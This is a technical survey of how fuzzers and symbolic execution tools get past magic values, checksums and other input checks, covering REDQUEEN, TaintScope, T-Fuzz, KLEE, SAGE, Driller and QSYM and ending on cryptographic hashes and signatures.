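Red Hat Bugzilla's *american-fuzzy-lop-4.35c is available* (2025) records a further AFL++ release in December 2025, and Edge's *AFL++* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists 4.40c as the stable version. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a chapter for a University of Wisconsin course, still describes AFL++ as "particularly popular and effective". The method has also spread to LibAFL, a library for building fuzzers. Its developers added their own version of the AFL++ mutator in the change *AFL++ RedQueen*, and later fixed how LibAFL records comparisons in the change *Fix cmplog implementation*.

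People who fuzz on many processor cores can get both speed and copying by running CmpLog on some cores and leaving it off on others. The fuzzing tool for Rust used to turn it on everywhere. AFL++ called this "counterproductive" and, in version 4.08c, gave users a way to turn it off.

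## Checksums and the removal of input checks

A fuzzer has to solve a magic value only once, but it has to correct a checksum every time it changes a byte that the checksum covers. After such a change, the program requires a different value from the one in the file.

If each altered copy of a file has a 1 in 2^32 chance of matching the file's 32-bit checksum, a fuzzer making 4,000 runs a second would get one copy past the check about every twelve days. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs a long series of such successes. According to Fioraldi, the chance that a generic fuzzer changes the protected bytes and restores the checksum at the same time is almost zero.

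*TaintScope* (Wang, Wei et al., 2010) illustrates the problem with a simple image format. Bytes 8–15 contain the width and height, and the file ends with a checksum of everything before it. The program calculates how much memory the image needs by multiplying the width by the height by four. A width of 65,536 and a height of 16,384 give exactly 2^32, which a 32-bit number stores as 0. The program then reserves far too little memory and writes the image past the end of it. A fuzzer could trigger this bug by changing eight bytes, but the program verifies the checksum first and stops because it no longer matches.

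Counting partial matches helps a little. If a fuzzer leaves the data alone and changes only a four-byte checksum field, it can find the right value one byte at a time, in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. But the next change to the data would make the checksum wrong again. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Corpus Distillation, that produced valid checksums for PNG images similarly, by tracking comparisons in bit-sized pieces. It did not know where the checksum was, so it had to try changes throughout the file.

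The usual remedy is to disable the check, fuzz the code behind it, and repair the checksum afterwards.

### Disabling checks by hand

Programmers who have the source code can leave the check out when they build a program for fuzzing. *SUT patching*, part of the security company Trail of Bits' testing handbook, recommends this for programs that use checksums. Several fuzzers, including libFuzzer and AFL++, define the name `FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION` during compilation. The program can skip its checksum test when that name is defined and keep the test in the version that users receive. Servo's *Constant png::decoder::stream::CHECKSUM_DISABLED* likewise documents a constant that turns off all checksum checks in a Rust PNG decoder during fuzzing.

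Flayer made this possible without source code. Drewry and Ormandy (2007) describe it as a tool that traces which decisions in a running program depend on the input and lets the user force their outcome. It can also skip a function call and return a value the user chooses. Google, where both developers worked, presented it as a compromise between purely random fuzzing and newer fuzzers that needed a full description of the input format or a large collection of sample files (Google, 2007).

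Drewry and Ormandy demonstrate the method on LibTIFF, a library for TIFF images. They gave its `tiffinfo` program a kilobyte of random data, and it printed an error saying the data was not a TIFF file. Flayer logged three input-dependent jumps before that message. They forced jumps and observed the results, and in this way got past the header and version checks to a different error message, about reading the file's directory. The source code at that point contained an integer overflow.

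Between the summer of 2006 and the paper's publication, the technique led to seven reported vulnerabilities in LibTIFF and one each in OpenSSH, OpenSSL and libPNG. Random data worked well for image files and some network protocols, but much less well for structured text such as web requests, because random bytes rarely form a valid request even with the checks removed.

Flayer leaves the user to construct an input that passes the original checks or work out that the bug is unreachable. If the user skipped OpenSSH's version check, for example, they only have to put a proper version string in front of the data. Skipping a check can bypass code that sets a value the program needs later, so the program no longer behaves as it should. Flayer also forces a jump every time the program reaches it, which can trap the program in an endless loop.

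### Finding and repairing checksums automatically

TaintScope, a fuzzer by Wang and colleagues, automates both the search for the check and the repair. It starts from a valid file and uses taint tracking to record which input bytes influence each conditional jump. Because a checksum covers many bytes, TaintScope treats any jump that depends on more than 16 input bytes as a possible checksum check.

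Compression produces many false candidates, because one decompressed byte may depend on the whole compressed file. When Adobe Acrobat read a PNG image, TaintScope found 5,805 candidate jumps. It then ran the program on several valid files and about a dozen damaged ones, and kept only the jumps that always went one way for valid files and the other way for damaged ones. In Acrobat, only the checksum test remained. The method also found the right checks in the seven other programs that Wang and colleagues tried, including one that used the hash function MD5 as its checksum.

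TaintScope then forces those jumps to go the way they would for a valid file, and fuzzes the program. It changes only bytes that reach sensitive operations, such as requests for memory. Image files of 770 to 7,462 bytes contained between 4 and 43 such bytes.

If an input causes a crash, TaintScope repairs its checksum. Let D be the data, C the bytes in the checksum field, and T the conversion that the program applies to that field before comparing it. The tar archive format, for instance, stores its checksum as octal digits, which the program has to turn into a number. The input passes if

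Checksum(D) = T(C).

Finding D and C together would require reasoning about the entire checksum algorithm. For something like MD5, that was beyond the constraint solvers of the time, which are programs that look for values satisfying a set of conditions. But TaintScope already has the D that caused the crash. With D fixed, the left side is a number c that the program computes during the run, so the solver only has to find a C for which T(C) = c, which doesn't involve the checksum algorithm.

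Wang and colleagues tested the repair by damaging the checksum fields of four valid files in different formats. TaintScope restored the original values each time but took between 272 and 573 seconds per file. It therefore repairs only inputs that crash the program.

TaintScope found 27 previously unknown vulnerabilities in programs such as Microsoft Paint, Google Picasa and Acrobat. Twelve of them came from fuzzing with a checksum check disabled. One was in wxWidgets, a toolkit for building graphical programs, which released the same memory twice if it could not get enough memory for a row of a PNG image. Triggering this bug required an extreme value in the image's width field, which is protected by a checksum.

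### Copying the value that the program computed

REDQUEEN repairs checksums without taint tracking or a constraint solver. To verify a checksum, a program calculates the correct value and compares it with the one in the file. During the comparison, the correct value is in a register or in memory, where the fuzzer can read it and copy it into the input, as it does with magic values. REDQUEEN can do this without analyzing how the program calculated the value.

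Aschermann and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. **Identify.** REDQUEEN looks for comparisons in which one value comes from the input and neither value is a constant written into the program. The values must also change when REDQUEEN fills the input with random bytes.
2. **Patch.** It replaces each such comparison with one that always succeeds.
3. **Fuzz.** It fuzzes the patched program and puts inputs that reach new code into a provisional queue.
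4. **Repair.** For each input in that queue, it copies the values that the program computed into the places where the program expects them.
5. **Verify.** It runs the repaired input on the unpatched program. If the input still reaches new code, it enters the real queue. If REDQUEEN cannot repair a comparison, it discards the input and removes the patch.

Bug 2 in the REDQUEEN listing shows why the order of repairs matters. With both checksum tests disabled, the fuzzer finds the input "01234567abcdefghRQ", which has "RQ" in the right place but two wrong sums. The inner sum should again be 163, or 0xA3 in hexadecimal. The outer sum also covers the letters "abcdefgh", which add up to 804, so it should currently be 804 + 163 = 967.

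REDQUEEN repairs the inner sum first:

| | Bytes 0–7 (outer sum) | Program expects | Bytes 8–15 (inner sum) | Program expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the fuzzer | "01234567" | 967 | "abcdefgh" | 163 |
| After the inner repair | "01234567" | 326 | 163 | 163 |
| After the outer repair | 326 | 326 | 163 | 163 |

Writing 163 into bytes 8–15 replaces letters that added up to 804 with one byte of 163 and seven zeros. The outer sum is now 163 + 163 = 326, or 0x146. REDQUEEN runs the program again, reads the new sum and copies it into bytes 0–7. The result passes both tests in the original program and triggers the bug. If REDQUEEN had made both repairs at once, it would have written 967 into the outer field, which the inner repair would have made wrong.

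Programs usually check the outer checksum first, so REDQUEEN starts with the last comparison and works backwards. It also records which comparisons each repair affects. If the first attempt fails, it uses this record to work out a valid order and tries again. In Aschermann and colleagues' tests, a program typically had fewer than five patches.

WEIZZ, the fuzzer by Fioraldi and colleagues, also copies the checksums the program computes into the input, in order of dependency. After each repair it restores the original check and runs the program. If the input no longer follows the same path, WEIZZ stops treating the comparison as a checksum test.

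Aschermann and colleagues measured the effect of checksum repair on lodepng, a small library that reads PNG images. A PNG file consists of chunks, each with a four-byte name and its own checksum. The chunk with the pixel data contains a further checksum inside it. They compared REDQUEEN with kAFL, the fuzzer on which it is built, in fifteen one-hour runs of each configuration:

| | Checksum tests removed by hand | Original library |
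|---|---|---|
| kAFL | Low coverage | Very low coverage |
| kAFL with a dictionary of PNG names | High coverage | Very low coverage |
| REDQUEEN, no dictionary | Same high coverage, slightly later | Slightly higher still |

With the checksums in place, the dictionary made no real difference, because the library rejected kAFL's files whether or not they contained the right names. REDQUEEN's small extra gain came from the code that calculates the checksums, which is part of the program again. On this one library, REDQUEEN did automatically what otherwise required a person to prepare a dictionary and patch the program.

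### T-Fuzz: reversing any check that stops the fuzzer

A fuzzer can also remove checks without knowing what they are for. *T-Fuzz* (Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer, 2018) starts from the observation that many checks only filter out unsuitable input. Removing such a check, for example a test for a magic value, does not create new bugs. Other checks, such as a test that a network packet has the right length, keep the program safe, and removing them can cause crashes that could not happen in the original program.

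Telling the two groups apart in advance takes slow and often fragile analysis, so T-Fuzz does not attempt it. It removes whatever checks the fuzzer can't pass and sorts out the crashes later. In Peng and colleagues' main example, the program reads two numbers, x and y. If x equals 0xdeadbeef, it writes a zero to the memory address y, which crashes the program for most values of y. T-Fuzz handles this program in six steps:

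1. **Fuzz until stuck.** AFL runs until it stops finding new coverage. It has not guessed 0xdeadbeef.
2. **Find branches never taken.** T-Fuzz lists every jump that no input has taken, although some input reached the point where the jump begins. Here this is the jump from the comparison to the write.
3. **Drop unpromising branches.** It ignores jumps outside the code of interest and jumps that lead quickly to the end of the program, since those usually handle errors.
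4. **Negate.** For each remaining jump, it makes a copy of the program with the condition reversed. In the copy, the write happens when x is *not* 0xdeadbeef.
5. **Fuzz the copies.** Almost any value of x now reaches the write, and the input x = 0, y = 1 crashes the copy. If AFL gets stuck in a copy, T-Fuzz makes further copies from it.
6. **Test the crash.** T-Fuzz collects the conditions under which the original program would follow the same path, and adds the condition that caused the crash. This gives x = 0xdeadbeef and y = 1. A constraint solver confirms that both can hold, and the solution is an input that crashes the original.

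Reversing a jump leaves every instruction at its old address, so T-Fuzz can match each step in the copy with a step in the original.

Peng and colleagues also give an example that should fail the test. A program stores four characters and prints the one at a user-chosen position, after checking that the position is between 0 and 3. Random four-byte numbers almost never fall in that range, so T-Fuzz treats the check as an obstacle and reverses it in its copy of the program. The copy accepts position 0x12345678, reads far outside the stored characters and crashes. The original could crash the same way only if the position were both between 0 and 3 and equal to 0x12345678. That is impossible, so T-Fuzz labels the crash a false alarm.

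### Results on the Cyber Grand Challenge programs

The main test used programs written for the Cyber Grand Challenge. The set contains 248 challenges with 296 vulnerable programs, and includes inputs that prove each known bug exists. Peng and colleagues ran each fuzzer for 24 hours per program, with the single word "fuzz" as the starting input. They compared T-Fuzz with AFL and with Driller, which combines AFL with concolic execution.

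T-Fuzz found bugs in 166 programs, Driller in 121 and AFL in 105. Driller used two processor cores per program, while T-Fuzz and AFL used one. AFL was given a dictionary of likely magic values extracted from each program, which made it a stronger baseline than a fuzzer without any help. Of the 166 programs, 45 contained checks that are hard for constraint solvers, such as checksums.

T-Fuzz missed the bugs in ten programs where Driller found them, and according to Peng and colleagues' slides, it succeeded in 55 where Driller failed. In three of the ten, a false crash kept T-Fuzz from reaching a real one. For example, if T-Fuzz reverses a test that a file opened successfully, the program may crash when it reads from the missing file, before it reaches a real bug. In the other seven, T-Fuzz had too many copies to fuzz in 24 hours.

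The number of copies was a much bigger problem in `who`, one of the LAVA-M programs with artificially inserted bugs. Nearly every inserted bug has its own check, and T-Fuzz produced 578 copies of the program. Five hours of fuzzing allows an average of 31 seconds per copy. Peng and colleagues report finding 63 of the 2,136 listed bugs (95 in their slides), while REDQUEEN found 2,134 by copying the expected values.

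Aschermann and colleagues criticise T-Fuzz because it starts a new fuzzing run for each hard-to-reach part of the program and does not remove false alarms while fuzzing, so it can spend more and more of its time on dead ends. REDQUEEN keeps a single queue and repairs every input before adding it.

Aschermann and colleagues' direct comparison of REDQUEEN with T-Fuzz is less conclusive. It uses 63 Cyber Grand Challenge programs previously used to test VUzzer. T-Fuzz found bugs in 29 of them within six hours and in 47 within 24 hours. Aschermann and colleagues could prepare starting files for only 54 of the programs, and they ran REDQUEEN on versions adapted to ordinary operating systems. REDQUEEN crashed 31 programs at first, and 40 after they added mutations suited to text and gave it four cores for two hours. They compare their 40 with T-Fuzz's 29 and leave out the 24-hour result. Both fuzzers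 eventually succeeded on about three quarters of the programs they tried, and REDQUEEN needed less processor time.

These programs were also all written for a contest. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a comparison of fuzzers on twenty real programs, found that results on artificial benchmarks may not match those on real software. Peng and colleagues also tested four real programs, using random 32-byte starting files. T-Fuzz caused 124 distinct crashes in `tiffinfo`, against 53 for AFL. It also crashed three programs that AFL didn't, and three of its crashes were new bugs, but the software that T-Fuzz uses to test crashes could not handle programs of this size.

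### False alarms and dismissed bugs

Removing checks produced fewer false alarms than one might expect. Peng and colleagues examined fifteen of the Cyber Grand Challenge programs in detail and found that T-Fuzz raised 42 alerts for fifteen real bugs, an average of 2.8 per bug and a median of 2. They cite false-alarm rates of around 90 per cent for tools that analyse compiled programs without running them, or about ten alerts per real bug.

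The crash test filtered out the false alarms but also dismissed some real bugs, three in the sample of fifteen. The total of 166 programs relies on the proof inputs that come with the data set, so it appears to include bugs that T-Fuzz could not have confirmed by itself. If the test dismissed one real bug in five throughout, T-Fuzz would have confirmed bugs in about 133 programs, still more than Driller's 121. A sample of fifteen is too small to make that estimate reliable.

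For LAVA-M, the numbers were:

| Program | Alerts | Real bugs among them | Real bugs dismissed | Reported share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `base64` | 47 | 43 | 3 | 6% |
| `md5sum` | 55 | 49 | 15 | 30% |
| `uniq` | 29 | 26 | 3 | 11% |
| `who` | 70 | 63 | 8 | 12% |

Some of these bugs failed the test because the program checks the same value twice. In an example from the slides, an inserted bug requires a value from the input to equal 0x12345678. One comparison controls only a printed message, and the other controls the crash. T-Fuzz reverses only the crash comparison, so an input with the wrong value crashes the copy. On that path, the message comparison requires the value to differ from 0x12345678, while the restored crash comparison requires it to be equal. T-Fuzz finds this contradiction and dismisses the bug, although an input with the right value would satisfy both comparisons.

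According to Peng and colleagues, the fifteen dismissed bugs in `md5sum` were behind checks on MD5 hashes. The solver could not decide whether the conditions had a solution, and T-Fuzz treats an undecided case as a false alarm. They use these same bugs to show T-Fuzz's advantage over Steelix on hard checks. But their explanation may overstate how hard the checks were, because Angora found all 57 listed bugs in `md5sum` even though Aschermann and colleagues describe Angora as unable to handle checksums.

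Newer tools that change the code around a program have the same problem with false alarms. When a fuzzer for a software library gets stuck, some systems ask a language model to rewrite the fuzz driver to call the library's functions differently. The new driver may use the library in ways its designers never intended, and the resulting crashes are hard to distinguish from genuine bugs. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that the developers of one such system, ProteusFuzz, acknowledged this problem.

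### A fault without an input that reaches it

The program CROMU_00030 is the clearest example of how a real bug can fail T-Fuzz's test. It simulates a game played over a wireless network. A counter called `step` starts at 0 and rises by one whenever the player sends a packet that passes several checks, including a checksum test and a check on the request. When `step` reaches 9, the program reads up to 25 characters of the player's name into a space that holds five, overwriting the memory after it.

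After about an hour, AFL was stuck at the checksum test. T-Fuzz made nine copies of the program, each with one check reversed. In one of them, the name prompt appeared immediately because the reversed check required `step` to be below 9, and AFL crashed that copy within two minutes. The whole process took about four hours. Driller never found the bug, because its solver could not produce a packet with a valid checksum.

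T-Fuzz then dismissed the crash. On the path it had recorded, `step` was still 0, while the original program requires `step` to be at least 9. This contradiction rules out only that path, on which the player sends no packets. The original program reaches the same faulty line by a longer path, after enough valid packets have raised `step`. Peng and colleagues had to confirm the bug by hand.

T-Fuzz had therefore found a real fault, but its crashing input worked only in the altered copy of the program. It classified the crash as a false alarm based on the solver's answer, which was correct but covered only one path. A tester who removes a check can learn that the code behind it is faulty, but must establish separately whether anyone can reach that code in the original program.

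For an ordinary checksum, the tester can usually settle this by copying the computed value, as REDQUEEN does. But a program can verify a digital signature without calculating a valid one, so the tester has no value to copy. Wang and colleagues say that TaintScope can find and bypass a signature check but cannot produce a test file with a valid signature. They advise developers to switch off such checks during testing because they may hide vulnerabilities. REDQUEEN would discard an input it could not repair, so the evidence of the fault would be lost. T-Fuzz would still record the crash, but someone would have to examine it by hand to find out whether it mattered.

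## Solving for an input with symbolic execution

Every check on an input is a condition on its bytes, so a tool can try to calculate bytes that satisfy it. Symbolic execution does this by running the program on unknowns instead of actual values. Whenever the program branches on an unknown, the tool records the condition for taking that branch. Together, these conditions form the path condition, and any input that satisfies all of them follows the same path. A constraint solver then searches for such an input.

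Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") collects the conditions along the path of one actual input. The following program has a magic value and one arithmetic step, with x standing for the 32-bit number in bytes 8–11:

```
if bytes 0–7 are "MAGICHDR"
  y = x + 3
  if y = 13   -> bug
```

Suppose the seed consists of "hello wo" followed by the number 5. If h stands for the first eight bytes, the search goes as follows:

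1. The program runs on the seed and rejects it. The path condition is h ≠ "MAGICHDR".
2. The tool reverses this condition, and the solver returns h = "MAGICHDR". The condition doesn't mention x, so x stays at 5.
3. The program runs on the new input, calculates y = 8 and misses the bug. The tool has stored y as the expression x + 3, so the path condition is now h = "MAGICHDR" and x + 3 ≠ 13.
4. The tool keeps the first condition and reverses the second. The solver returns x = 10, and the resulting input triggers the bug.

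The arithmetic check comes from Molnar's *Whitebox Fuzzing*. Copying the expected value, as REDQUEEN does, would not help directly, because the comparison involves 8 and 13 and the input contains no 8 to replace.

### KLEE: following many paths at once

*KLEE*, by Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, describes a tool of the same name that starts without a concrete input. At each branch, the solver works out which directions are possible under the conditions collected so far. If both are possible, KLEE copies the program's state and follows each direction separately. At operations that can fail, such as a division or a memory access, it also checks whether any input on the current path would cause an error.

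Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 GNU Coreutils, which are basic Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. KLEE's tests covered 84.5 per cent of the lines in these programs, compared with 67.7 per cent for the tests the developers had written over fifteen years. KLEE also found ten bugs, three of which had existed since at least 1992.

One of the old bugs was in `pr`, which divides files into pages for printing. The program calculates how many spaces to insert for a tab, and the calculation is safe only if the remainder of a division is never negative. Backspaces can make both the current position and the remainder negative. `pr` may then write up to 2T − 1 characters into a buffer that holds T, where T is the tab width. The solver can derive an input that triggers this bug from the arithmetic, even though no single constant guards it.

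Most of the Coreutils runs used a few short arguments, eight bytes of standard input, and one eight-byte file. That is enough to exercise much of a small command, but a PNG image's signature alone takes up eight bytes.

Solving was also slow, taking up 92 per cent of the running time without shortcuts. Cadar and colleagues made KLEE leave out conditions that share no unknowns with the question, and reuse answers to earlier questions. Together, these changes cut the average time for the same work from 300 seconds to 20.

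### SAGE: one path, with its conditions reversed in turn

*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* describes SAGE, which Godefroid, Levin and Molnar built at Microsoft to test Windows programs that read files. SAGE starts from a valid file, records a complete run of the program on it, then replays the recording to collect the path condition.

The SAGE paper illustrates the search with a program that compares four input bytes with "b", "a", "d" and "!" and crashes if at least three match. Only 1,021 of the 4.3 billion possible inputs cause a crash, or about one in four million. Starting from "good", SAGE collects four conditions, beginning with the first byte not being "b" and the second not being "a". It reverses each condition in turn, keeping the earlier ones and dropping the later ones, which gives four new inputs, "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Repeating the process on the new inputs eventually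 covers all 16 paths, including the five that crash.

Collecting conditions takes a long time because a recording may contain hundreds of millions of instructions, so SAGE reverses every condition to get as many new inputs as possible from each recording. To avoid repeating work, it notes which condition it reversed to create an input, and later reverses only the conditions that come after that one.

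The calculated inputs do not always follow the expected path, because SAGE cannot represent every instruction and library call exactly. SAGE runs each new input and ranks it by how much new code it reaches. An input that leaves the expected path and reaches no new code goes to the end of the list, so it has little effect on the search.

SAGE found more than 30 new bugs in large Windows applications. Without any information about the file format, it also detected a known critical flaw in animated-cursor code that extensive random fuzzing had missed. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar) describes its use at Microsoft from 2007 to 2012, which took more than 400 machine-years of computation. This kind of fuzzing found one third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. That is much stronger evidence of practical value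 than a benchmark of artificial bugs, although few organisations could have used as much computing time.

### Driller: a solver for when the fuzzer is stuck

Most branches don't need a solver, because random changes get past them quickly. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) therefore leaves most of the search to AFL. If AFL finds no new jump in the code after a set number of mutations, Driller traces AFL's most useful inputs symbolically. At each branch, it checks whether the other direction would be new and, if so, solves for an input that goes there. AFL then continues from that input.

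Stephens and colleagues give an example that neither fuzzing nor symbolic execution can solve alone. A program reads 100 characters and a four-byte number, and has a bug that appears only if exactly 25 of the characters are "B" and the number is 0x42d614f8. Symbolic execution splits into two paths at every character, which gives 2^100 paths. AFL can progress towards 25 Bs because its coverage record shows roughly how often a branch has run, but it is very unlikely to produce the number by chance.

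Driller starts from an AFL input with 25 Bs. It fixes each unknown byte to its value in that input, so it follows only one path. When it reaches the comparison with 0x42d614f8, it removes these restrictions but keeps the conditions for following that path. The solver then returns an input that still has 25 Bs and contains the number needed to pass the comparison.

The main experiment used 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, with up to 24 hours per program. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, AFL crashed 68 and Driller crashed 77. AFL got stuck on 41 of the 58 programs it did not crash. The solver produced a total of 101 new inputs for 13 of these 41 programs and none for the other 28. Nine of the 13 then crashed, including three that symbolic execution had also crashed on its own.

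In those 13 programs, AFL found 28 per cent of the jumps before it first got stuck. The solver's inputs added 15 per cent, and AFL found the remaining 57 per cent by mutating those inputs. In one program, which models electrical circuits, AFL found 58 blocks of code before it first got stuck, at a choice between two modes numbered 13,980 and 809,110. Driller needed three rounds of solving to reach the code with the bug, and crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

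The rise from 68 to 77 is modest, and Driller had more computing power. Both methods fuzzed each program on four processor cores, but Driller could also use 64 cores shared among all the programs. Eißfeldt (2016) pointed AFL's users to the paper in *'Driller' tool uses AFL*. Zalewski called the approach viable but said that finding new bugs in well-fuzzed, real-world code would be stronger validation.

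### QSYM: fewer conditions, checked by the fuzzer

In *QSYM*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2018) investigated why hybrids like Driller struggled with real software. They ran several programs symbolically without exploring other branches or solving any constraints. KLEE was still about 3,000 times slower than normal execution, and angr, the symbolic engine in Driller, was more than 321,000 times slower. Just tracking the unknowns was a serious bottleneck for these programs.

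QSYM reduces this work by treating an instruction symbolically only if it handles data from the input. If a block of code runs very often, as in a decompression loop, QSYM also records conditions from only some of the repetitions.

QSYM then solves only the conditions that involve the same input bytes as the branch it wants to reverse. If these have no solution or take too long, it tries the last condition alone. Yun and colleagues show why this can work with `file`, a program that identifies file types. Suppose the first byte of the input is "A". `file` first tests whether this byte is printable text (0x20 to 0x7e), and later tests whether it equals 0x7f, which marks a compiled program. On the recorded path, the byte passed the text test, so it cannot also be 0x7f. But the second test doesn't depend on the first, so QSYM can solve for 0x7f alone, and the new input reaches the second test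 by a different path.

A similar contradiction led T-Fuzz to dismiss the real bug in CROMU_00030. QSYM can ignore such contradictions because it runs each calculated input on the original program. If the input is wrong, the fuzzer discards it and little time is lost. Yun and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that this works only where checking an input is quick.

Yun and colleagues compared the symbolic parts of QSYM and Driller for five minutes on each of the 126 Cyber Grand Challenge programs, with fuzzing switched off. QSYM covered more code in 104 programs and less in 18. Driller did better where one new branch led directly to others, because it can continue past a branch in the same run, while QSYM has to start a new run.

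QSYM did less well on constants. In five hours, it found 1,368 of the 2,265 bugs listed for LAVA-M. REDQUEEN found 2,263 by copying values, without a solver. The two tests used different machines, but the gap is large enough to support Aschermann and colleagues' advice to try copying first.

QSYM found 13 new bugs in eight programs that other fuzzers had already tested heavily. Each program ran for three hours on a single workstation. In a separate test on the image library libpng, QSYM started from a file of 256 "A"s and reached more code in six hours than AFL did with 28 sample images. It also produced a valid hIST section, which stores how often an image uses each colour. None of the library's 141 sample images contained one.

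### The number of paths

*On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) isolates the weaknesses of symbolic execution with more than 60 small programs. Each contains a "logic bomb", code that runs only if the input meets a condition chosen to cause one kind of difficulty. Of the three tools tested, angr solved 21 bombs, KLEE 9 and Triton 3. Because the conditions are deliberately hard, these totals are a poor guide to how the tools perform on typical software, but the programs' small size makes it much easier to tell why a tool failed.

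Loops are hard for symbolic execution because every repetition can add another branch. In one of the bombs, the program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The bomb goes off only if the loop counter ends at 25. Each starting number can lead to a different sequence of branches, even though the code is only a few lines long.

Ordinary programs also have many paths. When Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on the Coreutils with one gigabyte of memory, the peak number of states held at once averaged 51,385 per program. SAGE, Driller and QSYM avoid storing so many states by following a single path, but they still have to choose which branch to reverse next, and a long run contains many branches.

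### The operating system

A program also receives data from the operating system, and a symbolic tool must track how that data depends on the input. One of Xu and colleagues' bombs passes a digit to a shell command that prints it, then reads the result back and tests whether it is 7. A person can see immediately that the digit should be 7, but a tool that follows only the program's own memory can't link the result to the input, because the digit leaves the program when it goes to the shell. Another bomb goes off if the input is the name of an existing file, and analyzing the program alone can't determine which files exist.

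KLEE has simplified models of about 40 system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, written in about 2,500 lines of code. The version of angr that Yun and colleagues examined supported only 22 of the Linux kernel's 337 system calls. Its model of `mmap`, which can make a file's contents available in memory, returned empty memory instead. Driller failed on five of the eleven real programs in their tests because of missing or faulty models.

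QSYM passes actual values to the real operating system. This avoids relying on a faulty model of the system, but QSYM may miss how a result would change with a different input. These occasional mistakes do little harm because its fuzzer checks the calculated inputs anyway.

### Table lookups and compressed data

A table lookup is difficult for symbolic execution when the input determines which position is read. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a program uses the input modulo 5 as a position in an array containing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then tests whether the value there is 5. A tool can treat this as five cases, one for each position. If the result of one lookup determines the position of the next, the number of cases multiplies. In the benchmark, angr could handle one level of lookup but not two.

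Decompression combines lookups with loops. When `file` examines compressed data, it decompresses the data with the zlib library. According to Yun and colleagues, a conventional concolic tool gets stuck there, collecting conditions that a solver can't solve. Meanwhile, it makes no progress on the rest of the program, much of which is unrelated to compression.

QSYM skips repeated blocks, which lets it move on to that other code. Skipping them does not solve the decompression, so QSYM can still fail to find a magic value that appears only after decompression, as REDQUEEN did.

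### Checksums and hashes

The fourth difficulty is a formula in which every bit of the result depends on many bits of the input. Peng and colleagues give the example of a compressed file format in which each file must begin with "SECO", continue with 95 different printable characters, and contain the correct CRC, a common type of checksum, for its compressed data. They wrote in 2018 that Driller could quickly get past the first two checks but would fail on the third, because the conditions were too complex for the solvers of the time. A checksum also stopped Driller in CROMU_00030.

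Such checksums are still insecure. CRC-32, the version used in PNG and ZIP files, is linear, which means that in data of a given length, flipping a particular bit flips the same bits of the checksum, whatever the other bits are. Each bit of the checksum therefore gives a simple equation. If a tester can change any four neighbouring bytes of the data, there are 32 equations with 32 unknown bits. These always have exactly one solution, which a computer can find almost instantly by standard algebra.

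A general-purpose solver may not detect these equations. Programs often calculate CRC-32 with a table of 256 entries, and the input determines which entry they use at each step. A symbolic tool then records a long chain of lookups that obscures the simple equations. Driller also makes the problem larger than necessary by letting every input byte vary when it solves for a branch. TaintScope avoids this by keeping the data fixed. The failure Peng and colleagues described was therefore a weakness of the tools of 2018, and a solver designed for linear equations would not share it.

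Cryptographic hashes have no such shortcut. One of Xu and colleagues' bombs compares the SHA-1 hash of part of the input with a stored value. SHA-1 mixes its data in 80 rounds, and Xu and colleagues say that symbolic tools in general cannot handle functions of this type. But this bomb depends on a single input character, so a fuzzer could set it off by trying all 256 values. Neither method would work if the bomb depended on a long, unpredictable input instead.

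### Help from language models

Since 2025, researchers have combined language models with symbolic execution in several ways. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) presents the model as an alternative to a solver for reasoning about the conditions on a path. One of its examples is whether x > y and z = x × y guarantee that z > y. They do not, since x = 1 and y = 0 give z = 0. A solver can settle a small question like this with certainty, but it may run out of time on a large one.

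If that happens, a concolic tool has to abandon the path even though a solution may exist, as *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) points out. The paper's design keeps the solver and uses a language model to direct it towards the most promising paths, which addresses the number of paths more than the difficulty of any single condition. *Cottontail* (2025) uses a language model to drive concolic execution for highly structured inputs, where changing one part of a file often makes another part invalid.

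*Symbolon* (2026) learns to transform the program's code for symbolic execution. It cites related systems that apply language models to smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and to language processors such as compilers. ATLANTIS, which uses a language model to generate new inputs when its fuzzer is stuck, won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025.

A language model's mistakes matter less when it proposes an input, because running the program shows at once whether the input works. QSYM checks its own guesses the same way. A model's judgement that no input can reach a piece of code is harder to trust, because no single run can confirm it. A solver that finds a contradiction has at least proved that the recorded conditions cannot all hold.

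A language model may recognise a file format or a checksum routine from its code, and could then write a short program to calculate the right value. With a cryptographic hash, the model has the same problem as a solver.

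## Cryptographic hashes and signatures as checks in software

A tester who can inspect a program can often get the correct input from it. Copying a constant, repairing a checksum and solving for a value all work this way. They succeed or fail depending on what the check reveals to someone who can read all the code and observe the program as it runs:

| What the program checks | What the tester can learn |
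|---|---|
| Whether part of the input equals a constant | The required value |
| Whether a field equals a hash of the other data | The required value for any data, because the program computes it |
| Whether a hash of the input equals a stored hash | The hash of the required value, but not the value |
| Whether a signature on the input fits a public key | How to recognise a valid signature, but not how to make one |

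If a field must match a hash of the other data, a strong hash gives no more protection than a simple sum, because the tester only has to compute the hash, not reverse it. TaintScope's repair method would work just as well with SHA-256.

Unlike a magic value, a stored password hash can't be copied from a debugger into the input to pass the check. The debugger shows both sides of the comparison, but the program hashes whatever is entered in the password field, so entering the stored hash produces a value that doesn't match it.

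A signature check is even harder to get past. Anyone who sees a correct password can reuse it, but a signature is valid only for the message it came with. People also tend to choose guessable passwords, while a signing key is normally a large random number.

### The cost of guessing

A random input has a 1 in 2^256 chance of hashing to a given 256-bit value, so finding a preimage by trial takes about 10^77 attempts on average. At 4,000 runs a second, that would take about 10^66 years.

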